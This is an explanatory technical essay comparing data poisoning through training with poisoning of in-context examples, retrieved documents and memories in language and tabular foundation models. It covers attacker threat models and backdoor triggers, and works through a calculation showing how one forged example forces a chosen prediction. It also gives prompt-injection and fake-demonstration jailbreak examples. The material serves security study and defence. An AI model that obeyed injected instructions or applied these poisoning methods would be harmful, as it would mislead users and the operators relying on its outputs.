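# Data poisoning through the prompt and through training: what changes when the attacker controls only the context

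## How models learn from training data and from examples in a prompt

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine learning model learns from. In its older form, the attacker tampers with training data, which a developer uses to set the model's weights. These are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Large language models, which predict text one word or word fragment at a time, can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability known as in-context learning. An attacker who can alter those examples can therefore mislead the model without tampering with its training.

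In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use "poisoning" only for the training phase, while He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, apply it to examples in prompts. Here, training-time poisoning means corrupting the data used to train a model's weights, and context poisoning means corrupting the input that a model with fixed weights uses to answer.

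### One task, two routes

Suppose a developer wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and has a pretrained language model and a stock of labelled reviews.

One option is fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already exists. The developer runs a batch of reviews through the model, compares its guesses with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows as the guesses get worse. Gradient descent then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, write one such step as

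θ₁ = θ₀ − η × (average gradient of the loss over the labelled examples),

where θ₀ stands for the weights before the step and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many steps the developer can delete the reviews. Whatever the model took from them now sits in the weights, and it classifies a new review from the text of that review alone.

The developer can also put examples in the prompt and leave the model's weights unchanged. A program draws five labelled reviews, called demonstrations, from a stored set called the demonstration pool and writes them in a fixed format, each followed by its label. It then adds the new review, called the query, without a label. The model continues the text, and the continuation is its answer. He et al. ran this procedure on sentences from film reviews, with five examples drawn at random for each prompt, using Llama 2 7B, an open model from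 Meta. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, which in other systems may also include instructions, retrieved documents or stored memories.

Let D be the training data, x the query and C the context. Fine-tuning computes the weights θ = Train(D), and the model then predicts f(x; θ). In-context learning keeps θ fixed, and the model predicts f(C, x; θ).

After fine-tuning, D affects later queries only through the weights. A corrupted review can therefore influence every later query, and deleting the file does not remove its effect. A corrupted demonstration affects the output only while it is in the context. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes in-context learning as "ephemeral and memoryless" for this reason, though a system that keeps fetching the same corrupted example from storage will keep repeating the damage.

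The model also receives the context C and the query x together, so it can rely heavily on a demonstration that resembles the query and ignore the other four, whereas training has to set θ before the query is known. The fixed θ in f(C, x; θ) comes from earlier training, so an attacker who poisoned that training could change how the model handles every context it later receives.

### Accounts of in-context learning

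The formula f(C, x; θ) doesn't specify how the model uses the demonstrations. Early large language models gained the ability to learn from examples in a prompt by training on ordinary text, without being trained specifically to do so. Three explanations of this ability matter most for poisoning, because each implies a different way for a bad example to do harm.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat it as a matter of working out which task is meant. During pretraining a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading in order to continue it sensibly. Given a prompt, it can use the same skill to infer what the demonstrations have in common. In simplified form,

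p(answer | C, x) = Σ p(answer | task, C, x) × p(task | C, x),

with the sum running over all the tasks the model might be facing. Five labelled reviews shift the probability towards "judge the sentiment" and away from, say, "name the genre". A wrong label, on this account, is misleading evidence about the task.

To test the idea, Xie and colleagues built an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens (the units of text a model processes), from five underlying "concepts", each a random process with its own rules for what follows what. Small models trained on this corpus did better when prompts contained more examples and when the examples were longer. The effect vanished when the corpus contained only one concept, and also when those transitions were random. But the models failed on prompts generated from concepts absent from the corpus, and their accuracy varied by 10 to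 40% depending on the order of the same four examples, which would not happen if they treated the examples as interchangeable pieces of evidence.

Later findings are mixed on whether models learn from context as a Bayesian would. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and handled kinds of function absent from pretraining. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models; its attention layers let each position in a text use information from other positions.) But *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that if a model adds an example it generated itself to the context, its predictions should stay the same on average, since it has learned nothing new. A Bayesian learner must have this property if its examples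 can come in any order. So the Bayesian account describes some behaviour well, but it cannot be literally true of every model.

A more mechanical explanation comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, who showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. The weights of the network do not move. The layer computes the prediction that a small linear model would make if someone had trained it for one step on the demonstrations. If that linear model starts with all its weights at zero, the prediction for the query x is

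ŷ = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x),

where N is the number of examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and the inner product xᵢ · x is large when the example and the query point the same way. Each demonstration thus adds its label, weighted by how well it matches the query. With +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, a flipped label pushes the sum the wrong way, and it pushes hardest on queries that resemble the altered review. When von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on random regression problems, the trained layers behaved almost exactly like gradient descent.

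They also cautioned that the result probably explains "a limited part of a complex process", and later work has strengthened the case for that caution. Shen and colleagues pointed out that these layers had been trained only on regression from examples, unlike a language model trained on ordinary text. The construction also needs some weight matrices that, at the size of LLaMA-7B (an earlier Meta model), would be more than 99.99% zeros, and the real matrices are nowhere near that sparse. Plain gradient descent averages over its examples, so their order doesn't affect the result, but LLaMA-7B's outputs changed when Shen and colleagues reordered eight demonstrations from a news-classification dataset.

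Attacks give a further test, because if two learners run the same algorithm, an example crafted to fool one should also fool the other. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) tested this on linear regression with 20 input features. Attacks built against the simplified transformer, which does perform a gradient step, failed against transformers of the standard GPT-2 design. Attacks also transferred poorly between transformers and ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a line, and even between larger transformers that differed only in the random seed of their training. Von Oswald is an author of both papers, so this is partly a revision of his own work. Similar accuracy on clean examples therefore seems to be weak evidence that two learners will fail in the same way on poisoned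 ones.

The last of the three explanations concerns where the learned task is represented in the model. As a transformer processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model compresses the demonstrations into one such vector and then applies it to the query. They ran a prompt with demonstrations and a dummy query, copied the final token's hidden state at a middle layer, and inserted it into a second run that contained the real query and no demonstrations. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept around 80 to 90% of normal in-context accuracy, compared with 10 to 20% for runs with neither demonstrations nor the vector. In a stricter test, where the demonstrations showed "give the next letter" but the inserted vector came from "convert to uppercase",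 the model produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. Poisoned demonstrations could then work by changing this vector, and He and colleagues designed their attack to do so.

A single task vector is not enough for some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that the vector acts like one demonstration blended from the original ones, which limits what it can express. They asked Llama-7B to switch the case of letters, lower to upper and upper to lower within the same prompt. Ordinary in-context learning scored 1.00, while the task vector scored 0.55, close to guessing. The vector scored at least 0.91 on either direction alone. He and colleagues found that adding random noise to the hidden states of every layer reduced accuracy on film reviews more than adding it to the single best layer, which also suggests that the information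 is spread across layers. Hendel and colleagues had studied only simple tasks with one-token answers.

These accounts overlap more than their starting points suggest. Dong and colleagues derive task vectors inside transformers that perform gradient descent, and He and colleagues treat hidden states as carriers of the inferred task. Experiments with small transformers in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) point to at least two modes, one that retrieves tasks familiar from training and one that generalises from the context to unfamiliar tasks. In the same paper, common assumptions about task vectors failed on an artificial language of nested brackets, whose long-range structure cannot be summarised compactly. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, a January 2026 survey, the mechanism "still remains an open question". An argument about poisoning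 that depends on only one of these accounts therefore deserves less weight.

### Poisoning, its aims and its measures

Zhao and colleagues sort poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal, and their categories also apply to attacks through the context. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy in general. In the film review example, the classifier would make mistakes on all sorts of films until it became unusable. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which queries to affect and what answer they should get. For instance, the classifier might label reviews of one particular film negative and handle all other reviews as before. A targeted attack is harder to notice because most users see the system working normally.

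A backdoor is a learned association that produces the attacker's answer only when a trigger is present. The trigger might be an odd phrase that ordinary reviewers never use. The classifier handles other reviews normally but labels a scathing review "positive" if it contains the phrase. The attacker needs access twice, once to plant the association through the examples and once to get the trigger into a query.

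Attacks also differ in what they change. A dirty-label attack gives some examples the wrong label, as when an attacker marks glowing reviews as negative. The simplest version is label flipping, which leaves the text alone and, with labels coded 0 and 1, changes y to 1 − y. A clean-label attack leaves every label correct and alters the reviews. A person checking the data sees a favourable review marked "positive" and finds nothing wrong, but small changes in wording have shifted how the model represents it. Zhao and colleagues describe a training-time variant called feature collision, in which the attacker adjusts an example until the model represents it much like a chosen target. For a film-review classifier, the attacker would reword a positive review until its representation is close to that of one chosen negative review. The trained model then calls that negative review positive too. The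 attack by He and colleagues is the counterpart in the prompt. It swaps words or characters, or appends a few tokens, and keeps the label.

Context poisoning resembles an evasion attack in that both happen after training. An evasion attack alters the query itself, whereas context poisoning corrupts the evidence around the query and can leave the query unchanged. Jailbreaking differs from both because the attacker wants the model to bypass its safety training and will often accept any unsafe reply.

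The natural measure of an untargeted attack is the fall in accuracy on ordinary queries. For targeted attacks and backdoors, it is the attack success rate, the share of attacked queries that receive the answer the attacker wanted. If 200 negative reviews contain the trigger and the classifier calls 150 of them positive, the attack success rate is 75%. This rate has to be reported with accuracy on clean queries, because it can include errors the classifier would make without the attack. If the classifier already mislabelled 20 of those reviews without the trigger, 10 percentage points were there before the attack. A classifier that answered "positive" to everything would score 100% without any backdoor. When the answer is a number, Anwar and colleagues use two squared errors, one measured from the true answer and one from the answer the attacker wanted.

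### Why tables make a clean test case

Poisoning through fine-tuning and poisoning through the prompt are hard to compare on film reviews, because a difference in their results could have several causes. Fine-tuning may use thousands of reviews while a prompt uses five, so one poisoned review is a tiny share of the training set but a fifth of the demonstrations. The language model has also learned what "positive" means before it processes any of the examples, and its answer depends on the format and order of the prompt.

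Tabular foundation models remove much of this difficulty. Such a model is a pretrained network that labels a new table row using the labelled rows in its context. For example, a table might have one row per film, with columns for running time, budget, number of cinemas and whether the film made a profit. A conventional method, such as a set of decision trees, fits its parameters to this table. The tabular foundation model was already trained on many other prediction problems, often artificial ones. It takes the table as context, together with the row for a new film, and predicts whether that film made a profit without fitting any parameters to the table.

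A tabular foundation model's context is therefore a labelled dataset, so C and D can be the same rows. A researcher can flip the profit label in 5% of them, give the same table to both learners and compare the damage at an equal poison budget, meaning the amount of data the attacker may corrupt. Anwar and colleagues make a simpler version of this comparison between transformers and least squares on regression data. However, a difference between the tabular foundation model and a freshly fitted decision tree may come from the model's pretraining as well as from learning in context. A table of numbers also has no wording to manipulate and no instructions that a false example could contradict, so results on tables carry over to language models only where wording and instructions play no part.

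## What each attacker can write, know and want

An attacker who poisons data has to choose which of the changes they can make best serves their goal. This optimisation problem takes a different form depending on whether a model will train on the poison or read it in the context. The difference affects how easily the attacker can test an idea, how much they must know about future queries and how soon the poison works.

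### Two optimisation problems

Let P stand for the attacker's changes, D_P for the training data after those changes and C_P for the context after them. Let s be a score that equals 1 when the model gives an answer the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. In a targeted attack only the chosen answer counts, and in an untargeted attack any wrong answer does. The training-time attacker then has to

choose P to maximise E[ s(f(x; θ_P)) ], where θ_P = Train(D_P),

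with E denoting the average over the queries x that the attacker cares about. One problem sits inside another here, because training is itself an optimisation and the attacker can judge a choice of P only by the weights that come out of it. Researchers call this bilevel optimisation. The context attacker has a single problem:

choose P to maximise E[ s(f(C_P, x; θ)) ], with θ fixed.

*Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) gives an instance of the nested problem. The attacker edits a public dataset for teaching language models to reason step by step. Each entry holds a question, a written chain of reasoning and a final answer, and the attacker alters only some of the chains. The score is 1 if, for example, the trained model recommends a particular VPN service when asked how to secure a home wifi network, a subject absent from the dataset. The paper writes the weights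 as a random draw from the training algorithm, since two runs on the same data can produce different weights. The attacker also wants the trained model to score better on standard benchmarks, because developers are more likely to adopt a dataset that improves their models.

Both attackers face limits on P. Besides having a fixed poison budget, an attacker may be unable to set labels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this a "label limit" in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) attack taxonomy. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) compared context attackers with different powers on tables of network traffic. One could change only labels, and another could rewrite a limited number of rows along with their labels. The most restricted attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly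 labelled rows entered the context, and favoured rows close to a row of the opposite class. This attacker caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even when such rows filled a fifth of the context.

In the simplest case the two optimisation problems are the same. The simplified attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues gives the same prediction as a linear model after one training step, so a formula solves the inner problem and a flipped label does as much harm through the prompt as through training. When a deep network is trained for thousands of steps, no such formula gives θ_P, so the attacker has to run or approximate the training to find out what a change does.

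Zhao and colleagues' survey of training-time attacks describes a label-changing method that tackles the nested problem directly. It uses projected gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves the poison in the direction that raises the attacker's score and then pulls it back inside the allowed limits. Other training-time attackers avoid the inner problem. An attacker using feature collision, for example, needs only a network's representation of the target.

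Context attackers take shortcuts as well. He and colleagues could not score a demonstration by the wrong answers it caused, because their attacker does not know the model or the test queries. The attacker instead runs an open model as a stand-in, pairs each demonstration with a dummy query, and looks for the change in wording that maximises

min over layers l of ‖ u_l(e) − u_l(e′) ‖.

Here e is the original demonstration, e′ the altered one, and u_l the hidden state of the prompt's final token at layer l, scaled to length 1. Because the objective takes the minimum over layers, the attacker has to increase the disturbance in whichever layer has changed least, so that no layer keeps its original state. The objective contains no term for the answer. An attacker who uses it assumes that disturbed hidden states lead to mistakes and that a disturbance found on one model carries over to another.

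The attacker in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) does no search. The attacker copies the table row whose prediction is the target, gives the copy the wrong label and writes it over a randomly chosen row of the context. So the optimisation problem describes the best possible attacker, but a much simpler one may do nearly as well.

### Cost, foresight and timing

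An attacker can test a candidate poison in the context by running the model once for each query. Alparslan obtained eleven predictions for each of his 1,480 target rows from each tabular foundation model without changing any weights: one from the clean table, five from tables with one to five wrongly labelled copies, and five from tables in which the same copies carried the true label. When he gave the poisoned tables to a random forest and two other conventional models, he had to fit the models again for each table. This takes little compute on tables of at most 2,400 rows. For a large language model, a single test could require a whole fine-tuning run, or a pretraining run if the attacker targets that stage, and the attacker would need several runs because training is random.

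This advantage helps a context attacker only if they can run the victim's model or a good substitute. In He and colleagues' work, the pool contributor never sees the victim's answers and can test poison only on a substitute.

A context attacker may also know the query before choosing the poison. Write s(P, x) for the score that poison P earns on query x. For any model and any set of allowed changes,

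max over P of E[ s(P, x) ] ≤ E[ max over P of s(P, x) ].

An attacker who can choose a fresh poison for each query does at least as well as one who must fix a single poison in advance for all queries. A training-time attacker almost always has to fix the poison in advance, because the developer trains the model before the queries arrive. If the attacker cares about only one query and knows it well ahead, fixing the poison early does no worse than choosing it when the query arrives.

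An attacker who poisons the context can know the query, but doesn't always. Alparslan's attacker may know it exactly, having submitted it. Someone who contributes to a demonstration pool writes before the queries exist, so is in much the same position as someone who poisons training data.

When the attacker must add the poison depends on how the operator builds the context. Alparslan separates a "frozen" context, which the operator fixes once and reuses for all later predictions, from a "live" one, which the model reads from a working table each time. Poison must get into a frozen context before the operator fixes it, just as it must get into training data before training. In a live context, a new row affects the next prediction. He describes three ways of using tabular models that read the context at prediction time: running the model as a function inside a database, letting a software agent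 assemble the rows in response to a request, and retrieving the rows nearest to each query from a larger pool. In all three, the context is live if people keep writing to the source.

Training-time poisoning can happen after deployment if a model retrains often, which brings it close to poisoning through the prompt. Vassilev and colleagues recount how Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself in real time from its conversations, in 2016. Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours. Attackers also sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and submitted near-copies of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make its classifier mislabel that family. In each case, the attackers wrote their poison after the first release and relied on later updates to train on it. These attacks still count as training-time poisoning because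 they work by changing the model's weights.

| | Training-time poisoning | Context poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker writes | Training examples or their labels | Demonstrations, table rows, documents or memories that a model with fixed weights will read |
| When it takes effect | After a training run on the poison, once the new weights are in use | At the next prediction whose context contains the poison |
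| Who feels the effect | Potentially every user of the trained model and of models built on it | People whose queries draw on the poisoned source |
| What the attacker must know | Roughly how the developer will train, and which queries to aim at, well in advance | How material gets into the context, and the query itself for an attack on one case |
| What the attacker must get past | Data cleaning, dilution by clean data, and later training stages | Write permissions, the selection of examples or documents, and any check at prediction time |

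### Who can write to the context

An attacker who "controls the prompt" could be any of several people with very different powers, and the harm falls on different victims.

An attacker who contributes to a demonstration pool has little power. He et al. give this attacker full access to part of the pool, such as the examples for one task. The attacker does not know which language model will receive the examples, how many go into each prompt or what template surrounds them. Because a program draws the examples at random, a poisoned one may not appear in a given prompt. The victims are the developer who assembled the pool and the people who rely on the classifier. This access is realistic when a company gathers labelled examples from customers or contractors, but less so when a developer writes five examples by hand.

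The lead author has since raised a similar doubt in a position paper, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which argues that much of the literature fails to justify its assumptions about access. The paper points out that users usually collect their own demonstrations, and that small sets are easy to check. It applies the same criticism to training data, because developers filter web text before pretraining and supervise the writing of later training data, so an outsider cannot simply insert examples. It does accept some routes as practical, such as editing a Wikipedia page shortly before a data collector takes a snapshot of the site.

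*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) assumes a far stronger attacker. In its backdoor method, ICLAttack, the attacker controls the whole deployment, including the instruction, the demonstrations and the template, while users can only submit queries. In one version, the attacker adds a trigger sentence to some correctly labelled demonstrations, and the backdoor activates when a query contains the same sentence. In the other, the trigger is the template's wording, which the attacker changes around some of the demonstrations and around the query without altering the user's text.

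The victims of ICLAttack are the users of the service. But an attacker who runs the entire deployment has easier options, such as replacing the model's answer before the user sees it. The threat is more plausible if the attacker only supplies a set of demonstrations to a business that runs the model. An employee might read the demonstrations before using them, and their correct labels would help them pass that check. The template version is less useful to such a supplier, because someone would still have to apply the altered template to the queries under attack.

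Alparslan's attacker can add and overwrite entries in the database that supplies the model's context. The attacker needs neither access to the model nor knowledge of its weights, and decides how many rows to poison without watching its predictions. Alparslan gives the example of someone who records cases with their outcomes and also submits an application. Just before the model assesses the application, that person could enter a copy of it with the desired outcome. The victim is the organisation that relies on the prediction, or another applicant if the attacker targets someone else's case.

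Many employees have write permission as part of their ordinary work, so this access is more plausible than control over a prompt. The attacker must still know the feature values of the target row, be able to enter an outcome as well as a case, and get the poison into the context in time. The last condition always held in Alparslan's experiments because the attack wrote directly into the context. When a table is too large for the context, whether the poison gets in depends on how the system picks rows. Random selection would often miss it, whereas retrieving the nearest rows would always select an exact copy of the query.

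An attacker can also reach the context by writing a document that gets retrieved. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the query and adds them to the context. If the collection is the open web, almost anyone can contribute to it. If it is a hospital's internal records, the attacker must first get past access controls, and He, Xing and their co-authors stress that many RAG databases are internal. The document must then rank high enough to be retrieved and change the model's answer. The victim is usually the person asking the question, who never sees the attacker and may never see the document.

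A memory entry is similar, except that the collection consists of notes or past interactions that a system has saved for itself. An attacker may be able to create an entry by using the system, without permission to edit the store directly. This can harm other users if they share the memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to reach the victim's another way, such as through a document that leads the victim's assistant to save something false.

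Finally, the user writes the query and often the examples too. A user who supplies false examples in a private chatbot session mostly misleads themselves. There is a victim only if the answer matters to someone else, as with the applicant who also edits the database, or if the user is trying to get something the operator has forbidden.

Neither attacks through the prompt nor attacks through training are more realistic in general. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that prompt attacks have limited practical use because they require intervention at run time, by intercepting user inputs, controlling system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or injecting demonstrations. This is a fair objection to ICLAttack, but it applies poorly to someone who writes a web page or contributes to a pool, because that attacker writes once and can leave before the victim asks anything. The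 attacker they study similarly uploads a dataset and waits for downloads. One dataset of this kind had about 76,000 downloads a month, so the route is plausible, but the attacker cannot choose who downloads the dataset or what further training they do.

### Evasion, prompt injection and jailbreaking

In the expression f(C, x; θ), training-time poisoning alters θ, context poisoning alters C, and evasion alters x. An evasion attacker has to

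choose δ to maximise s(f(C, x + δ; θ)), with C and θ fixed and δ small.

Nassiri and colleagues test these two deployment-time attackers separately. Their evasion attacker can shift the values in the query row by a limited amount but cannot change the context. This attacker finds a useful shift by training a substitute network to imitate the victim's output probabilities, which requires querying the victim. Flipping labels in the context does not require query access.

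Backdoors fall into both categories, since the attacker plants an association in C and places the trigger in x. Nassiri and colleagues count the backdoor as a context attack because the model learns the association from the context. That seems right, since the trigger would have no learned meaning without the poisoned rows. An extreme trigger value could still disrupt a model by itself, so it is worth testing the trigger on a clean context too.

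For tables, C and x are separate inputs. A language model reads both as one stretch of text, and the division between them exists only in the program that builds the prompt.

"Jailbreaking" refers to an attacker's aim and "context poisoning" to a method, so one attack can be both. For example, a user could try to jailbreak a model by filling the prompt with false demonstrations, such as invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful requests, in the hope that the model continues the pattern. Someone who flips labels in a pool of film reviews is poisoning the context but not jailbreaking the model, because misclassifying a review breaks no safety rule.

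Prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in text that the model should treat as data, is harder to separate from data poisoning through the prompt. Alparslan distinguishes the two by saying that injected instructions steer a language model, while "forged evidence" steers a tabular one. The distinction is exact for tables, which have no place for an instruction. Four cases show how well it works for text.

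Forged evidence can mislead an assistant without containing any instructions. Suppose a user asks which days a museum is open, and the assistant retrieves a web page that falsely claims it is open on Mondays. The assistant answers wrongly because it did what the user wanted, which was to look up the answer and report it.

Suppose the same page also contains a line telling any assistant that reads it to recommend a certain ticket seller. This line is a smuggled instruction. A model that obeys only its operator and its user, and treats everything else as information, would ignore the instruction but still give the wrong opening days. Separating instructions from data could stop the smuggled instruction, but the false fact calls for checking the source or comparing it with others.

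The test gets less clear as statements come closer to commands. A page might claim that official policy requires assistants to recommend this seller. That is grammatically a statement of fact, but a model that treats it as true may act as though it had received an order. The difficulty is deeper for demonstrations, where evidence and instruction partly overlap. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, demonstrations show the model which task to do. Twenty reviews with consistently reversed labels are evidence that the task is to reverse the sentiment, and they could have the same effect as a written instruction to reverse it. The model that obeys only its operator would offer no protection, because the operator put those examples in the prompt to define the task.

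In the third case, a user mislabels examples in his own prompt. If he does so by accident, the data is bad but there is no attacker. He may also do it on purpose for a good reason, perhaps to see how the model handles an unusual labelling rule, in which case the model is right to follow his labels. He is jailbreaking if he does it to obtain forbidden output, and poisoning a bank's context if he does it to obtain a loan decision that the bank will act on. The text of the prompt could be much the same each time. The situations differ in whether the writer had the authority to set the task and in who is harmed by a wrong answer.

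The last case is a poisoned conversation that a company later uses for fine-tuning. During the chat, the false examples affect only the replies in that chat. Once the company trains on the transcript, they can affect other people's chats, as happened with Tay. It makes sense to classify each effect by its route, so the conversation begins as context poisoning, or as a harmless private experiment, and becomes training-time poisoning when it changes the weights. The attacker may also need different text for each route, because text that misleads a model immediately might not survive the company's data filter or have much effect after training, and text that works well in training might do nothing noticeable in the chat.

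### How the NIST taxonomy classifies these attacks

NIST's current taxonomy (March 2025) covers predictive and generative AI separately and sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. In both cases, data poisoning happens during training and requires control over training data. At deployment, predictive systems face evasion and generative systems face prompting attacks. Its index of attack types has no separate entry for context poisoning.

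For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues separate prompting attacks mainly by who carries them out. In a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the primary user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party alters a resource that the system will read, such as a web page or document, and the primary user is often the victim. Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to alter such resources "resource control". They trace the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

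The false museum page therefore counts as indirect prompt injection, even though it contains no command. Vassilev and colleagues list "knowledge base poisoning" as an indirect injection technique, with PoisonedRAG, an attack on document collections, as an example. They describe indirect injection both as a way to "inject system prompts", which suggests commands, and as a way to affect a system by manipulating what it reads, which also covers false facts. Grouping commands with false facts makes sense when deciding who may write to a source, since the attacker needs the same access for both. The grouping is less useful for choosing a defence inside the model, because stripping out commands leaves the false facts in place.

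Tabular foundation models fit NIST's scheme badly. They make predictions, so they belong in its predictive half, but poisoning there requires control over training data and evasion requires control over the test input, and the context is neither. Alparslan classifies his attack as "targeted poisoning" in NIST's terms and adds that the context takes the place of the training data. That is reasonable, because the attacker supplies false labelled examples to change one chosen prediction. But it means that false evidence in the context counts as poisoning when the context is a table and as prompt injection when it is a document.

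Other authors disagree about the word "poisoning". Zhao and colleagues restrict it to training (section 1). He, Xing and their co-authors start with a definition about training but extend it to every source of data a language model uses at any stage, including demonstrations, retrieved documents and the stored memories of agents. Chaudhari and colleagues use "test-time poisoning" for attacks through prompts and demonstrations. Nassiri and colleagues call those attacks "context-time" and use "test-time" for evasion. A reader who compares success rates for "test-time attacks" across these papers could easily be comparing false examples with altered queries.

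The same uncertainty appears in law. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, training data are data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data are the data on which the system bases an output. Alparslan notes that a context resembles input data because it arrives at prediction time and isn't used to fit parameters, but it also resembles training data because the model learns from the labels in it. He leaves the classification to legal assessment. The choice may matter less for high-risk systems, because he reads Article 15(5) as requiring measures against attacks on both kinds of data.

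## How much one poisoned example can move a prediction

The damage a single poisoned entry can do depends on what the attacker can write and on how the model combines that entry with the rest of the context. Anwar and colleagues studied a transformer with one simplified attention layer, trained on linear regression. They proved that an attacker who replaces one example in the prompt can make this model output any number.

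### Forcing an output with one row

In their set-up, each regression problem has a hidden vector w of 20 weights. An example consists of 20 random numbers x and a label y = w · x, and the model has to predict the label of a query from M such examples. Leaving out a constant, the trained model predicts

ŷ = (1/M) × Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_query),

which is the gradient-descent formula from section 1 with a learning rate of 1. Nothing in the formula limits the size of one example's term. Suppose the attacker replaces one example with a forged pair (x_adv, y_adv), and let r be the part of the prediction that comes from the other M − 1 examples. Then

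ŷ = r + (1/M) × y_adv (x_adv · x_query).

To get a chosen output y_bad, the attacker solves for the label:

y_adv = M × (y_bad − r) / (x_adv · x_query).

A solution exists unless the inner product is exactly zero, which has probability zero for random features. The attacker can also fix any nonzero label and solve for the features.

In a prompt with M = 40, the other examples might contribute r = 1.0 to the output, and the forged example's inner product with the query might be 2. The attacker then needs a label of 40 × (−2) / 2 = −40 to get an output of −1. If M = 400 and everything else stays the same, the label must be −400. Genuine labels in these problems have a standard deviation of about 4.5, so even −40 is about nine standard deviations from the mean.

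The missing constant makes these labels somewhat larger in magnitude. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) derives the full prediction rule. With d features and training prompts of N examples, the rule multiplies the simplified prediction by 1/(1 + (d+1)/N), which is 40/61 for d = 20 and N = 40. If the other examples still contribute 1.0 to the output, the forged label for M = 40 becomes −61. For M = 400 it becomes −610 if the model trained on prompts of 40 examples, and −421 if it trained on prompts of 400. The theorem doesn't depend on the constant. Anwar and colleagues show that the theorem holds at every point in training, because the prediction rule always has the form (1/M) × Σ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_query for some nonzero matrix W.

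Now suppose the system rejects any label outside ±10. With the same inner product of 2, and again leaving out the constant, a forged row contributes at most 10 × 2 / 40 = 0.5 in either direction when M = 40, and 0.05 when M = 400. If the genuine rows still contribute 1.0, the attacker needs to forge a tenth of the context to bring the prediction to −1, which is four rows when M = 40 and forty when M = 400.

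A cap on labels gives less protection if the attacker also chooses the features. A typical query in these problems has a squared length of about 20. With M = 40 and an ordinary label of 5, the attacker can set x_adv to −0.8 times the query. This makes the inner product −16, so the row contributes 5 × (−16) / 40 = −2, as required. Every number in the row has an ordinary size, so a filter that checks values one at a time would let it through. With M = 400, the attacker would need −8 times the query, and the row would stand out.

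These calculations require the attacker to know the query, the other examples and the model's weights, so someone who contributes to a pool before the query exists can't do them. If that person plants an example with ordinary features and a label of −40 in a context of 40 examples, it pushes the prediction up for about half of random queries and down for the other half, typically by about the size of a genuine label. The attacker does serious untargeted damage but doesn't control any particular answer.

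Honest mistakes in the labels do less harm than forged examples. Zhang and colleagues show that independent errors average out as the prompt gets longer, even if every label contains one. Forged examples all shift the prediction in the same direction, so forging a tenth of the examples does as much harm in a long prompt as in a short one.

In classification, labels are bounded because each must be one of the classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, analysed a one-layer linear transformer with labels of +1 and −1. Some examples were outliers, with an extra pattern in the input that made the label unreliable. The model could still classify correctly if fewer than half of the examples were outliers. So nearly the same layer that fails after one forged number can tolerate many bad examples when the labels are classes, although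 no attacker had optimised these outliers against the model.

The same paper compares this transformer with Mamba, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step. A one-layer Mamba multiplies each example's term by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that example and those after it. After the model is trained on prompts with outliers, the gate suppresses them, and the model can stay accurate even when outliers make up most of the context. The proof covers only outliers that combine patterns from training, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new pattern. The gate also gives more weight to examples near the query, so the position of a forged row would matter in Mamba, though it doesn't in the linear transformer.

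### Attacks on standard transformers

Anwar and colleagues also attacked GPT-2-style transformers. Their main model had eight layers and about 6.4 million parameters, and was trained from scratch on the same 20-feature problems with 40 examples per prompt. No formula gives the poison for such a model, so they searched for it. They picked some examples at random, set their features or labels to zero, then adjusted these values over 100 gradient steps to move the prediction toward the target. This requires full access to the model's weights. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts and three training runs.

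Changing the features of one example was enough to bring the prediction close to the target. Changing labels generally took several examples, whereas in the linear transformer one label is enough. Changing features was likely more effective because an attacker can adjust twenty numbers in an example's features but only one in its label. Changing both worked slightly better than changing features alone.

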